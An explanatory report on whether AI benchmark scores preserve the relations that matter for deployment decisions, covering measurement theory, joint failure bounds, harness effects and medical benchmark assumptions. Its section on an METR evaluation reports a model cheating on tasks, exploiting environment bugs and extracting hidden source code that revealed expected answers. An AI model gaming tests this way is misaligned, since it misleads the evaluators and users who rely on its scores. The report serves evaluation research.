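# Whether benchmarks preserve the relations among behaviours that matter in deployment

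## What it means for a benchmark to stand in for use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare or assess AI systems. The tasks might be several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or customer requests that an AI agent has to carry out in a mock online shop. A benchmark always tests a system, which combines a model (the trained network) with a harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around it). Changing the harness can change the score even when the network stays the same.

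A hospital choosing between two systems to answer patients' questions wants to know how each will behave with its patients, but it usually has to decide before any patient has tried either. It therefore uses a benchmark score as a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what it wants to know. Regulators rely on proxies as well. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the high-risk class take on considerably more obligations.

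How good a proxy has to be depends on the decision. If the hospital only wants the better of two systems, the test has to rank them correctly. If the hospital can tolerate only so many wrong answers, the ranking doesn't help, and the test has to measure the failure rate accurately. If the danger lies in two failures happening together, even accurate rates for each may not be enough, because they don't show how often the failures coincide.

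### Criteria, constructs and kinds of validity

The outcome in use against which someone checks a proxy is the criterion. For the hospital it could be the share of patients' questions that the system answers wrongly. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or honesty, and that people infer from behaviour. (Salaudeen and colleagues apply "criterion" to anything directly measurable, in use or not. The narrower meaning is the one a deployment decision needs.)

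In their example, a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could conclude that it will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a short step to something that can be measured directly. Or one could conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. That is a long step to a construct, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores carry little information about any of these. A longer step needs more evidence, so the same scores can be good evidence for the first conclusion and poor evidence for the second.

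Training against benchmarks may widen the gap. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) introduces the term "behaviorally approximate" for systems whose outputs resemble those of a capable system under benchmark conditions but which lack the mechanisms needed for that capability. On its account, performance then fails to transfer because the system learned exactly what the benchmark made visible. The paper argues this from how benchmarks shape development and does not measure how often it happens. If the mechanism is missing, a claim that the system genuinely reasons is false, but a claim about its errors on patients' questions can still hold if those questions are similar to the ones on the test.

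In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test has content validity when its tasks cover all the cases that matter to the claim. It has criterion validity when its scores agree with an accepted outside standard or predict it. It has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity when it separates constructs that should be distinct, so that a test of honesty doesn't merely track fluency. It has structural validity when its internal structure matches that of the construct. If honesty has two loosely related parts, for example, the test items should fall into two loosely related groups. Psychometricians often write down such expectations in advance as a nomological network, a set of expected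 relations among constructs, tests and outcomes.

"Structural validity" also has a broader sense, agreement between the relations in the test and the relations in use. A test could be valid in the psychometric sense but not in this one. For example, its items might fall neatly into two groups, as the theory predicts, while the two kinds of failure nearly always occur together on the ward. From here on, this report focuses on the broader sense, which it always calls "structural validity in the broad sense", and uses "structural validity" alone for the psychometric sense.

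### Reasoning about one thing through another

The idea behind the broad sense is older than AI benchmarks. People learn about bridges from scale models and about bones from X-rays. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer named this "surrogative reasoning", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) adopts the term for any reasoning about a stand-in that yields claims about its target. Swoyer explained that such reasoning works because the two share a structure. If the parts of the stand-in relate to one another as the parts of the target do, one can work out a result on the stand-in and apply it to the target.

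Another philosopher in the same literature, R. I. G. Hughes, split the process into three activities that fit a benchmark well. First, somebody takes the test to denote some future use, for example by letting its questions stand for patients' questions. Then they work out a result within the test, such as that system A made fewer errors than system B. Finally, they interpret the result as a claim that A will make fewer errors with patients. The risk lies in this last activity, because the claim about patients can be false even when the arithmetic is flawless.

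The representational theory of measurement gives "common structure" an exact meaning. It is one of several accounts of measurement, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* treats as complementary. In this theory, a scale of measurement is a function φ that assigns a number to each object in a set E and preserves the relations among the objects as relations among the numbers. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives the general form, in which whenever objects e₁, …, eₖ stand in a relation R, the numbers φ(e₁), …, φ(eₖ) stand in the corresponding numerical relation. Such a function is a homomorphism. It need not be one-to-one, since two rods of the same length get the same number. A one-to-one function that preserves the relations in both directions is an isomorphism.

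Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to AI with the relation "is at least as capable as". Write a ⪰ b when system a is at least as capable as system b. Then φ is a scale of capability if, for all systems a and b in the set,

a ⪰ b ⇔ φ(a) ≥ φ(b).

In words, one system is at least as capable as another exactly when its number is at least as large.

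The arrow has to run both ways. If it ran only from left to right, a benchmark on which every system scored 100% would count as a scale of capability, because 100 ≥ 100 holds whichever system comes first. Mathematicians call the two-way version a strong homomorphism. Rizza (2025) credits Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes with a systematic account, in 1963, of when one exists for psychological traits.

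Not every relation can be represented by giving each object a single number. For an ordinary ranking, Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, require a weak order, which is a relation that is transitive (if a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c, then a ⪰ c) and connected (for any two objects, at least one of a ⪰ b and b ⪰ a holds). Perrier doubts that AI capability is connected, since a system may excel at some tasks and lag at others. If A writes better code and B gives better medical answers, neither is at least as capable as the other at both tasks. A leaderboard with a single column still ranks one above the other, showing an order that doesn't hold between them. To avoid this, one can restrict the comparison to a single task or report several numbers for each system.

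When a benchmark stands in for use, it helps to replace "capable" with a relation that can be checked against records, such as "fails no more often with this hospital's patients than". With φ as the benchmark score, the formula then states that systems rank in the same order on the test as in use, which is rank preservation. The replacement also weakens an objection. *Two Myths of Representational Measurement* (2021) rejects the idea that one can first read the qualitative structure of objects off the data, independently of any numbers, and then look for numbers to match. The objection seems to apply to capability, because people judge which system is more capable largely by looking at scores, so checking the scores against "capability" tends to be circular. Failure counts from the hospital's own records provide a separate source of evidence, though somebody still has to decide what counts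 as a failure.

### What a number permits

More than one scale can usually represent the same relation, as metres and yards both do for length. The theory sorts scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the four types that Perrier and Ferrante et al. describe. Luce and Suppes also discuss the absolute scale, on which the numbers can't be changed at all.

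| Scale type | Permissible changes | Ordinary example | Example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different classes different | Country of residence | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Sweetness classes of sparkling wine | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Temperature in Celsius | A capability estimate from a statistical model of test answers |
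| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Training time |
| Absolute | None | A head count | Share of test cases failed |

In this theory, a statement about scores is meaningful only if no permissible change of scale alters whether it is true. Calling 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C is meaningless, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. For the same reason, leaderboard ranks cannot show that one system is twice as capable as another.

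Researchers have long disagreed about whether the scale type should also dictate which statistics people may compute. In information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, Norbert Fuhr has argued for strict adherence to Stevens's rules and Tetsuya Sakai for a more lenient approach. Ferrante and colleagues (Fuhr among them) took common measures of search quality, replaced each value with its rank position so that the steps between values became equal, and reran the significance tests on several standard collections. This reversed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly. That figure is specific to search measures and shouldn't be carried over to language-model benchmarks, but it does show that the dispute has practical consequences.

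One score can belong to two scale types at once, which causes much confusion. A score of 80% is absolute as a share of test items answered correctly, but may be only ordinal as a measure of capability. Going from 80% to 90% may not take the same increase in capability as going from 70% to 80%.

### Two correct scores and an unknown danger

An illustration with invented figures shows what separate scores leave out. The hospital's test has 1,000 patient questions, and every one of them calls for a warning to see a doctor. A system answers 200 questions wrongly (20%) and omits the warning on 300 (30%). The hospital can live with a wrong answer that carries a warning, because the patient will probably see someone who corrects it. It fears the unwarned error, a wrong answer with no warning. Call the number of those x. The two totals then settle every other cell:

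| | Warning omitted | Warning given | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | x | 200 − x | 200 |
| Right answer | 300 − x | 500 + x | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

No cell can hold a negative number of questions, so x must be at least 0 (top left), at most 200 (top right) and at most 300 (bottom left). The bottom right cell adds no further limit, because 500 + x is positive whenever x ≥ 0. So x can be anything from 0 to 200, and the rate of unwarned errors can be anything from 0% to 20%.

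The general version needs only the rule that the probabilities of events which exclude each other add up. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, q the probability of a missing warning, and j the probability of both together. The event "at least one of the two failures" splits into three pieces that exclude each other: a wrong answer only (p − j), a missing warning only (q − j), and both (j). Their sum is p + q − j. No probability exceeds 1, so j ≥ p + q − 1. Nor can j be negative, or larger than p or q. Together:

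max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3 they give 0 and 0.2 again.

Systems at both ends of the range could plausibly exist. At 0%, the system warns whenever it is wrong, perhaps because the questions it gets wrong are also the ones that make it cautious. At 20%, it never warns when it is wrong. If the two failures were independent, the rate would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%, but we can't infer independence from the two scores because they don't measure how the failures are related.

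Testing on more questions doesn't narrow the bounds, because they apply even when both rates are known exactly. The two scores can also rank systems in the wrong order by safety. Suppose a second system answers 25% of the questions wrongly and omits the warning on 35%, both worse than the first system. It could still make unwarned errors on only 2% of questions, while the first system makes them on 15%. A hospital that chose the first system for its better scores would then have chosen the more dangerous one.

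If one test recorded both failures on the same questions, the problem is easy to fix by counting the questions on which both occurred. A report that gives only the two totals leaves all 201 possible values of x in the same evidence fiber, the set of cases that would produce the same report. If the error rate and the warning rate come from benchmarks with different questions, there is no joint count to recover. Sometimes the joint count is unnecessary. A system that errs on 1% of questions cannot make unwarned errors on more than 1%, so if the hospital can accept that rate, it does not need to know anything about the warnings.

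### The right order at the wrong level

The opposite can happen too. In a second invented illustration, four systems fail on 1%, 2%, 3% and 6% of test cases. In use, every rate is four percentage points higher, so they fail on 5%, 6%, 7% and 10%. The order of the systems and the gaps between them are unchanged, and the correlation between the test rates and the rates in use is 1, whether computed from the rates or the ranks. But if the hospital's limit is 4%, three of the four systems pass on the test and none passes in use.

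Adding a constant to every number is harmless for Celsius temperatures but not for failure rates, because a failure rate is a probability and probability has an absolute scale. Luce and Suppes show why. If probabilities only had to add up properly for events that exclude each other, any positive multiple of them would do equally well, and an event could have a "probability" of 50.1. Independence removes that freedom. Two events A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The certain event X counts as independent of itself, so P(X) = P(X) × P(X). Only 0 and 1 solve that equation, and X is not impossible, so P(X) = 1, which fixes the scale. A rate four points higher means 40 more failures in every thousand cases, which is a different fact about the world, while a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit states the same fact in other units.

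The shift also changes ratios. The second system fails twice as often as the first on the test, but only a fifth more often in use (6% against 5%). A prediction that the first system would halve failures in use would therefore be wrong, even though the test and use results are perfectly correlated.

Preserving relations and preserving levels are therefore separate requirements, though not entirely symmetrical ones. If each system's failure rate on the test exactly matched its rate in use, the test would also rank the systems correctly on that failure. Nearly exact rates don't guarantee the correct ranking, because with an error of one point either way, systems at 2% and 3% can change places. Even exact rates for each failure taken separately don't determine how often failures occur together, as the unwarned errors showed.

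### Shared structure is cheap

Philosophers of science have debated for decades what makes one thing represent another, and the view that shared structure is enough has met strong objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects. Nelson Goodman observed that any two things are similar unless we restrict which similarities count. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He denied that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, since it had never seen him and didn't intend to depict him. Isomorphism is stricter than resemblance, but it isn't enough for representation either. A pendulum and a certain electric circuit have the same mathematical structure, but that doesn't make either one represent the other. Isomorphism also runs in both directions, whereas a photograph can represent a wing without the wing representing the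 photograph.

A further difficulty is that the mathematical notion of structure treats a relation as only a list of the objects that stand in it, so "mother of" and "to the left of" are the same relation if their lists match. On this definition, one can nearly always find some relation in the target that fits. This worry goes back to an objection Max Newman made in 1928.

A benchmark can rank systems in the same order as some measure of their use purely by chance. Suppose a test ranks five systems, and a company's logs hold a hundred quantities about their use, such as reply length, complaints, time per task and refunds. Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders. If all hundred quantities were unrelated to the test and to one another, and each ranked the systems at random without ties, the chance that at least one would match the test's order exactly would be 1 − (119/120)¹⁰⁰, or about 57%.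 Someone who searched the logs for agreement afterwards would therefore quite likely find it, even though the test was unrelated to anything in them.

Declaring that a benchmark represents a use is not enough either. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen have argued that a salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar if somebody declares that it does. Their critics reply that nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from it. Likewise, nobody can learn about medical safety from a set of questions called a "medical safety benchmark" until someone shows how its scores relate to medical safety. The salt shaker becomes slightly informative if the pepper mill represents Mozambique, and left and right on the table represent west and east. If the shaker is to the right of the mill, one can then infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, but nothing about the size of either.

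The standard reply draws on Ronald Giere's proposal that models come with hypotheses, in which a user states in what respects, to what degree and for what purpose the model resembles its target. Adding such a hypothesis also works for accounts based on isomorphism. It gives representation a direction and allows a representation to be wrong. If matching structure were what made a benchmark a stand-in, a test that got the order wrong would not be a stand-in at all, which is absurd. With a stated hypothesis, the test is a stand-in because someone uses it as one, and a bad one if the hypothesis is false. Contessa's *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* makes a related distinction between valid and sound inferences. A user who interprets the stand-in in terms of the target can draw inferences that are valid even if they are not sound. For example, "A failed less on the test,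 so A will fail less with patients" can follow correctly from a mistaken interpretation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reply weakens the original theory. If users and purposes make one thing represent another, shared structure is only one style of representing, or a standard of accuracy. Ghins's *The structural view of representation* defends a larger role for it, arguing that representation is an action with a user and a context, but that it succeeds only if there is a homomorphism. Scientific practice gives some reason to doubt this, since useful models freely distort their targets, for instance by treating the sun as a perfect sphere. The disagreement matters less for benchmarks than for physics, because the hospital needs a standard of accuracy only for the relations its decision depends on. A test with far harder questions than patients ask can serve the hospital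 just as well, as long as it preserves those relations.

In practice, the reply requires someone to write down a prediction before looking at the records. The hospital might predict that the four systems, each in the harness it will deploy, will rank in the same order by unwarned-error rate on patients' questions over the next three months as on the test, and that no system's rate will differ between the two by more than one percentage point. The records could refute the prediction about order without refuting the one about levels, or vice versa.

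## Deciding which relations must be preserved

The hospital could write down a prediction because it already knew what it was worried about. Often nobody has decided what to worry about before the benchmark results arrive, and people then assume that whatever the benchmark measures is what matters. It is safer to start from the decision and use it to choose the test. Here is how the hospital might do this (the details are invented) when deciding whether a system may answer patients' messages overnight, with no nurse on duty.

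1. State the decision and what would change it. The hospital will switch the system on if at most 2% of its answers are unwarned errors. Otherwise the messages wait until morning.
2. Name the system: the model's version, the prompt, the tools and the records it can open.
3. Describe the conditions of use. Patients write their own messages, often leave out something important, and can reply to the answer. Nobody checks it.
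4. List the behaviours that the decision depends on, including any that no benchmark scores. Here they are wrong answers and missing warnings.
5. Write down the relation that has to be the same on the test as in use, and how large an error is tolerable. The hospital needs the rate of unwarned errors to within half a percentage point, so it will want to see 1.5% or less on the test.

Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend deciding at the start how much risk is tolerable, and asking for stronger evidence where more harm is possible. A claim about reasoning needs independent replication if it supports medical triage, but much less evidence if it supports a puzzle game. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short version of their framework for policymakers, reduces it to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? These questions work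 well for checking a seller's claim, but a buyer has to produce a claim before using them, and the list above is meant for that step.

Different decisions need different relations, and each leaves the test free to be wrong about something else.

| Decision | What the test must preserve | What the test may get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the best of several systems | Order, at least at the top | Every level, and the order among the losers |
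| Certify that a failure rate is below a limit | The level of that rate | How the system compares with others |
| Accept more of one failure to get less of another | The slope, meaning how much one rate changes per unit change in the other | A constant error in either rate |
| Rely on a warning | The joint distribution of errors and warnings | How the system compares with others |

A ranking isn't always enough to choose a system. If the best one costs twice as much as the runner-up, a hospital also needs to know how much better it is.

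To illustrate the slope, again with invented figures, suppose a stricter prompt makes the system refuse more questions and answer fewer wrongly. On the test, it raises refusals from 10% to 20% and cuts wrong answers from 8% to 3%, which is two extra refusals for each wrong answer avoided. In use, it raises refusals from 15% to 25% but cuts wrong answers only from 9% to 8%, which is ten extra refusals for each wrong answer avoided. A hospital willing to accept up to four extra refusals per avoided error would adopt the stricter prompt based on the test, but the trade-off in use would be worse than it was willing to accept. The test still ranked the prompts correctly on wrong answers, since the stricter prompt gave fewer both times. If every rate had instead been five points higher in use than on the test, the test would have given the wrong levels but the right slope, and so the right trade-off.

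Relying on a warning is harder. A patient who trusts the warnings takes the absence of one as reassurance, so what matters to her is how often an unwarned answer is wrong:

P(wrong | no warning) = j / q,

where j is the rate of unwarned errors and q the rate of missing warnings. In the earlier example q was 0.3 and j could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so anywhere from none to two thirds of the unwarned answers could be wrong.

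### How much has to match

Machine-learning researchers and policy researchers have long argued about whether benchmarks are any good. In *Compass and certificate*, an essay from the Stanford AIMS Lab, Koyejo thinks both sides are right because they have different uses of the same score in mind. A developer comparing two training methods needs a compass, a score that shows which is better, while someone deciding whether a system is safe to allow needs a certificate, a score whose level is meaningful in itself. Rankings can hold even when scores change. For example, image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points on a new version of the ImageNet test but kept almost the same ranking. But Koyejo warns that this is only one kind of change, and that training aimed at a benchmark can make the ranking unreliable too.

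The essay ties the distinction to who bears the consequences of a mistake. A developer who misreads a benchmark used as a compass usually loses a training cycle. When an unready system passes a safety threshold, the people it harms usually had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot, but a regulator often has to rely on public evidence before deployment or intervene afterwards. The regulator also faces developers who optimise against whatever limit it sets. On this view, the typical error is to use a number produced for comparing systems as a certificate, without new evidence.

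No single outcome can settle a claim about capability, such as the claim that a system can reason. Such a claim seems to need a nomological network, an account of how the capability relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI evaluation still lacks an explicit one.

They themselves think no general standard could exist, because claims that go further beyond a score need more evidence. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This view is widely held but not universal. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is only that a system answers such questions accurately, GPQA measures this directly, and one need only check that its questions cover the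 three fields and that the result holds in other settings and formats. If the claim is that the system answers scientific questions in general, one has to show that GPQA scores predict this, for instance by comparing them with results on real graduate exams. The human experts' scores give some standard of comparison, but the GPQA paper has no evidence of such prediction. If the claim is that the system has general reasoning ability, every kind of validity has to be considered, and it isn't clear that GPQA even separates reasoning from memorised knowledge.

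A test that reliably predicts an outcome useful to the hospital may be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what ability it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues draw this point from the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen.

For the overnight decision, a compass would lead the hospital to the best system on offer, but that system may still make unwarned errors on 5% of messages, so a correct ranking isn't enough. A full network could show that the benchmark measures something like medical competence. The rate of unwarned errors would remain unknown, because correlations don't determine rates, and the hospital would have collected a lot of evidence it can't use. The claim-centred view works best here because it requires only what the hospital listed.

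However, it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the GPQA claims are subjective. It also assumes that somebody can state the claim. A company releasing a general-purpose assistant can't list the assistant's uses in advance, let alone check each one, so it has to rely on some account of which abilities go together, and the network is useful for that.

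### The same model in a different harness

The list asks for the harness and the conditions of use because behaviour depends on both. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this as

B = f(M, S, C),

where B is the deployed behaviour, M the model's weights, S the scaffolding (roughly, the harness plus the user interface) and C the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose oversight.

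They describe two hypothetical clinical deployments of one model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two respond differently to the same question about a drug interaction, although M is identical. So nobody can work out B from M alone unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

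The logic is fine, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Every benchmark already runs the model M in some harness S₀ and context C₀, so the score is f(M, S₀, C₀), and its usefulness depends on how f changes with S and C. If the effects are additive, so that f(M, S, C) = a(M) + b(S, C), a new harness shifts every model's score by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, so the shift doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants the best system. The ranking can change when model and harness interact, so that a harness helps one model but not another.

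Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for such an interaction by running three models under four system prompts. One prompt was plain, one told the model to ask for missing details, one told it to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, and one told it to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Each model got 15 medical, legal and technical questions under every prompt, for 180 transcripts in all. In 12 of the 15 questions, the user had left something out. Two outside coders, who couldn't see which prompt had produced each transcript, scored the transcripts from 0 to 2 on three behaviours, including verification support, or how far the reply helps the user check it. The table gives the mean scores for verification support on the 12 incomplete questions.

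| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Plan and confirm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Support checking | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The prompt that asks for verification support raises Claude's score to the maximum and leaves GPT-4o's unchanged. It also moves Claude into first place, ahead of Llama, which leads under the plain prompt. A buyer who ranked the three models on a plain-prompt benchmark and then deployed the winner with the verification prompt would have picked the wrong model.

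With 12 questions per cell, this evidence is only suggestive. The paper tests whether prompts matter within each model, not whether the reversal between models is real, and the differences for Llama are not statistically significant (p = 0.063). The coders tightened their definitions after a first round and then rescored everything. The last prompt asks for exactly what the coders were scoring, so the experiment partly tests which models follow that instruction. No real users took part, so it isn't evidence about C.

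Claude helped users check its answers about as much when they had supplied all the details as when some were missing. It averaged 0.75 for verification support on the complete questions and 0.79 on the incomplete ones. A mean score doesn't show whether the help comes when the user needs it.

The paper also proposes that evidence from one level, such as single replies, gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a higher level, such as deployment. If that means a deployed system can do no better than it did on the test, the table contradicts it, because Claude's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when the prompt changed.

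The paper's other study is an audit of what benchmarks score in the first place. Two coders read the papers and documentation for 11 benchmarks and rated each as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured) on eight properties of interaction, including clarifying vague requests, letting the user steer the process, and verification support. They agreed on 81 of 88 ratings, or 92%. Some of that would happen by chance, since most ratings are 0, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

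κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The published κ of 0.85 implies chance agreement of about 49%. Adding five benchmarks brought the total to 16 and κ to 0.87. Agreement was weakest on clarifying vague requests (κ = 0.577).

None of the 16 benchmarks scored verification support. Only τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents working under a company's rules, got even partial credit for steerability. Using real data didn't guarantee realistic scoring. WildBench draws its tasks from over a million real chatbot conversations, but it scores single replies against a checklist.

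The coders settled borderline cases by the stricter reading, which pushes these results towards zero. For instance, one coder gave the benchmark suite HELM partial credit for verification support, but the final rating was 0. The results also depend on the choice of eight properties, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different rubric would have produced a different audit. Even so, none of these 16 benchmarks gives a buyer a score for whether users can check the answers.

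Their remedy is to publish a six-row statement with any alignment score. The rows give the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interaction, the harness, the context, and the combinations of these that the evidence covers. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. A claim that a model "is aligned" then becomes the narrower claim that model M, in harness S and context C, scores X on certain behaviours.

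### What benchmark authors leave unstated

Two large reviews show how much of such a statement a buyer can fill in from what benchmark authors publish. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. They screened these by keyword, with a language model and by hand, and 29 experts coded the 445 that introduced a benchmark.

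Most papers (78.2%) define what they mean to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers give uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a difference in rank is noise. Just over half (53.4%) offer evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, and 31.2% compare it with a more realistic setting. For the other two thirds or so, buyers have no published comparison to help them judge whether even the ranking of models would hold in deployment.

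The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged only 0.524 on another chance-corrected scale. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, and treat their counts as indicative rather than exact. Only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. In 79%, a pass or fail rate is the main or only result, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish more severe harms from milder ones. If a benchmark counts failures without weighing their severity, a system with ten trivial failures gets the same score as one with ten disastrous failures. 68% test only isolated exchanges, so they cannot detect failures that build up over a conversation.

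Pass rates also don't reflect how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a system doesn't refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. In their test, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, about twice the rate. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a large log of real conversations, and hateful ones 0.14%. Multiplying gives roughly 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a sixfold difference. The calculation treats every reply that isn't a refusal as equally bad. It also assumes that the system refuses real requests as often as test requests, which is the point in doubt. But it shows why a certificate needs facts about use that no benchmark contains.

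### When a person comes between the answer and the outcome

A correct medical answer helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the assumptions behind a medical benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversations, for example that patients describe their symptoms as completely as doctors do. Researchers can test these by comparing the benchmark's conversations with real ones. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that patients follow the advice, and testing them requires studies of people.

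They apply this to a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean, who is also the first author of the review of 445 benchmarks. Given complete, doctor-written cases, language models named the right condition 95% of the time. When members of the public used the models as assistants, the figure fell to 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues split the fall into steps:

| Setting | Accuracy | Fall |
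| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor-written cases, one message | 95% | |
| Patient-written messages, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient-written messages, conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| People deciding with the model's help | 34% | 30 points |

They assign the first 31 points to task assumptions and the last 30 to outcome assumptions. If that is right, a more realistic benchmark could have predicted about half of the fall, and no benchmark could have predicted the rest. The split is rough because, as they point out, changing the assumptions in a different order could give each a different share. The 30 points are also a remainder, so that figure includes the effect of any difference nobody thought of. They don't expect the numbers to hold elsewhere.

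In the same trial, the relation between two behaviours changed. The models had to name the condition and choose what to do about it, such as staying at home or going to hospital. On the test they did far better at naming the condition (95%) than at choosing the action (56%). With real people the order reversed, with 34% for the condition and 44% for the action. Anyone who had concluded from the test that diagnosis was the safe part to hand over would have been wrong.

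Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, on which a benchmark's designers record facts such as who wrote the cases and whether the model's output counts as the final decision. A hospital then marks which of these hold on its own wards. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, puts the card first in a sequence of four stages. The hospital compares the card with its own setting, collects real conversations, tests the task assumptions on them, and only then pays for behavioural studies or a trial. That order makes sense because the hospital can rule out a system that fails on real conversations without paying for an expensive trial.

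### One time horizon, two behaviours

Sometimes a single score mixes two behaviours, and the result depends on how the tester combines them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

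| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but adds that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

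To see where the spread comes from, suppose a system attempts 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves 40 successes out of 70, or 57%. In general, if s is the share of honest successes and c the share of cheating attempts, the three scores are s, s + c and s / (1 − c), which all agree only when c is zero. Discarding the cheating attempts amounts to assuming that the system would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. In Sol's case, it also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

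The counting rule can also change how systems rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, though recounting Opus 4.6's attempts by the same rule could change that.

The right rule depends on the decision. An assessor who wants to know Sol's maximum ability can't treat a cheating attempt as proof of inability, so 11.3 hours may be too low. METR turned to other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A firm that wants to delegate long programming jobs has no use for work that only looks finished, so it should start from 11.3 hours. But it also needs the rates of honest success, cheating and open failure at each task length, measured in its own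 harness, because METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how much a model cheats. If the firm can't tell cheating from honest work, it would much rather have a system that fails openly, but the 11.3-hour figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

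## Testing whether the scores determine the decision

A time horizon of 11.3 hours did not help a firm that needed to know whether a system fails openly or cheats. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) offers a general test, which is to look for two cases that have the same reported evidence but call for different actions. The report determines the decision if no such pair is possible, and otherwise leaves it open, however accurate the scores are.

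### Evidence, action and the rule between them

Let S be the set of cases under consideration. For the hospital, a case is a system that it might switch on. The evidence map E gives, for each case, everything the benchmark report records about it. The action D gives, for each case, what the hospital ought to do, considering how the system really behaves in use. In these terms, an evidence fiber is a set of cases with the same value of E. The benchmark is complete for the decision when some rule φ turns the evidence into the right action every time:

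D = φ∘E, which means D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every case s in S.

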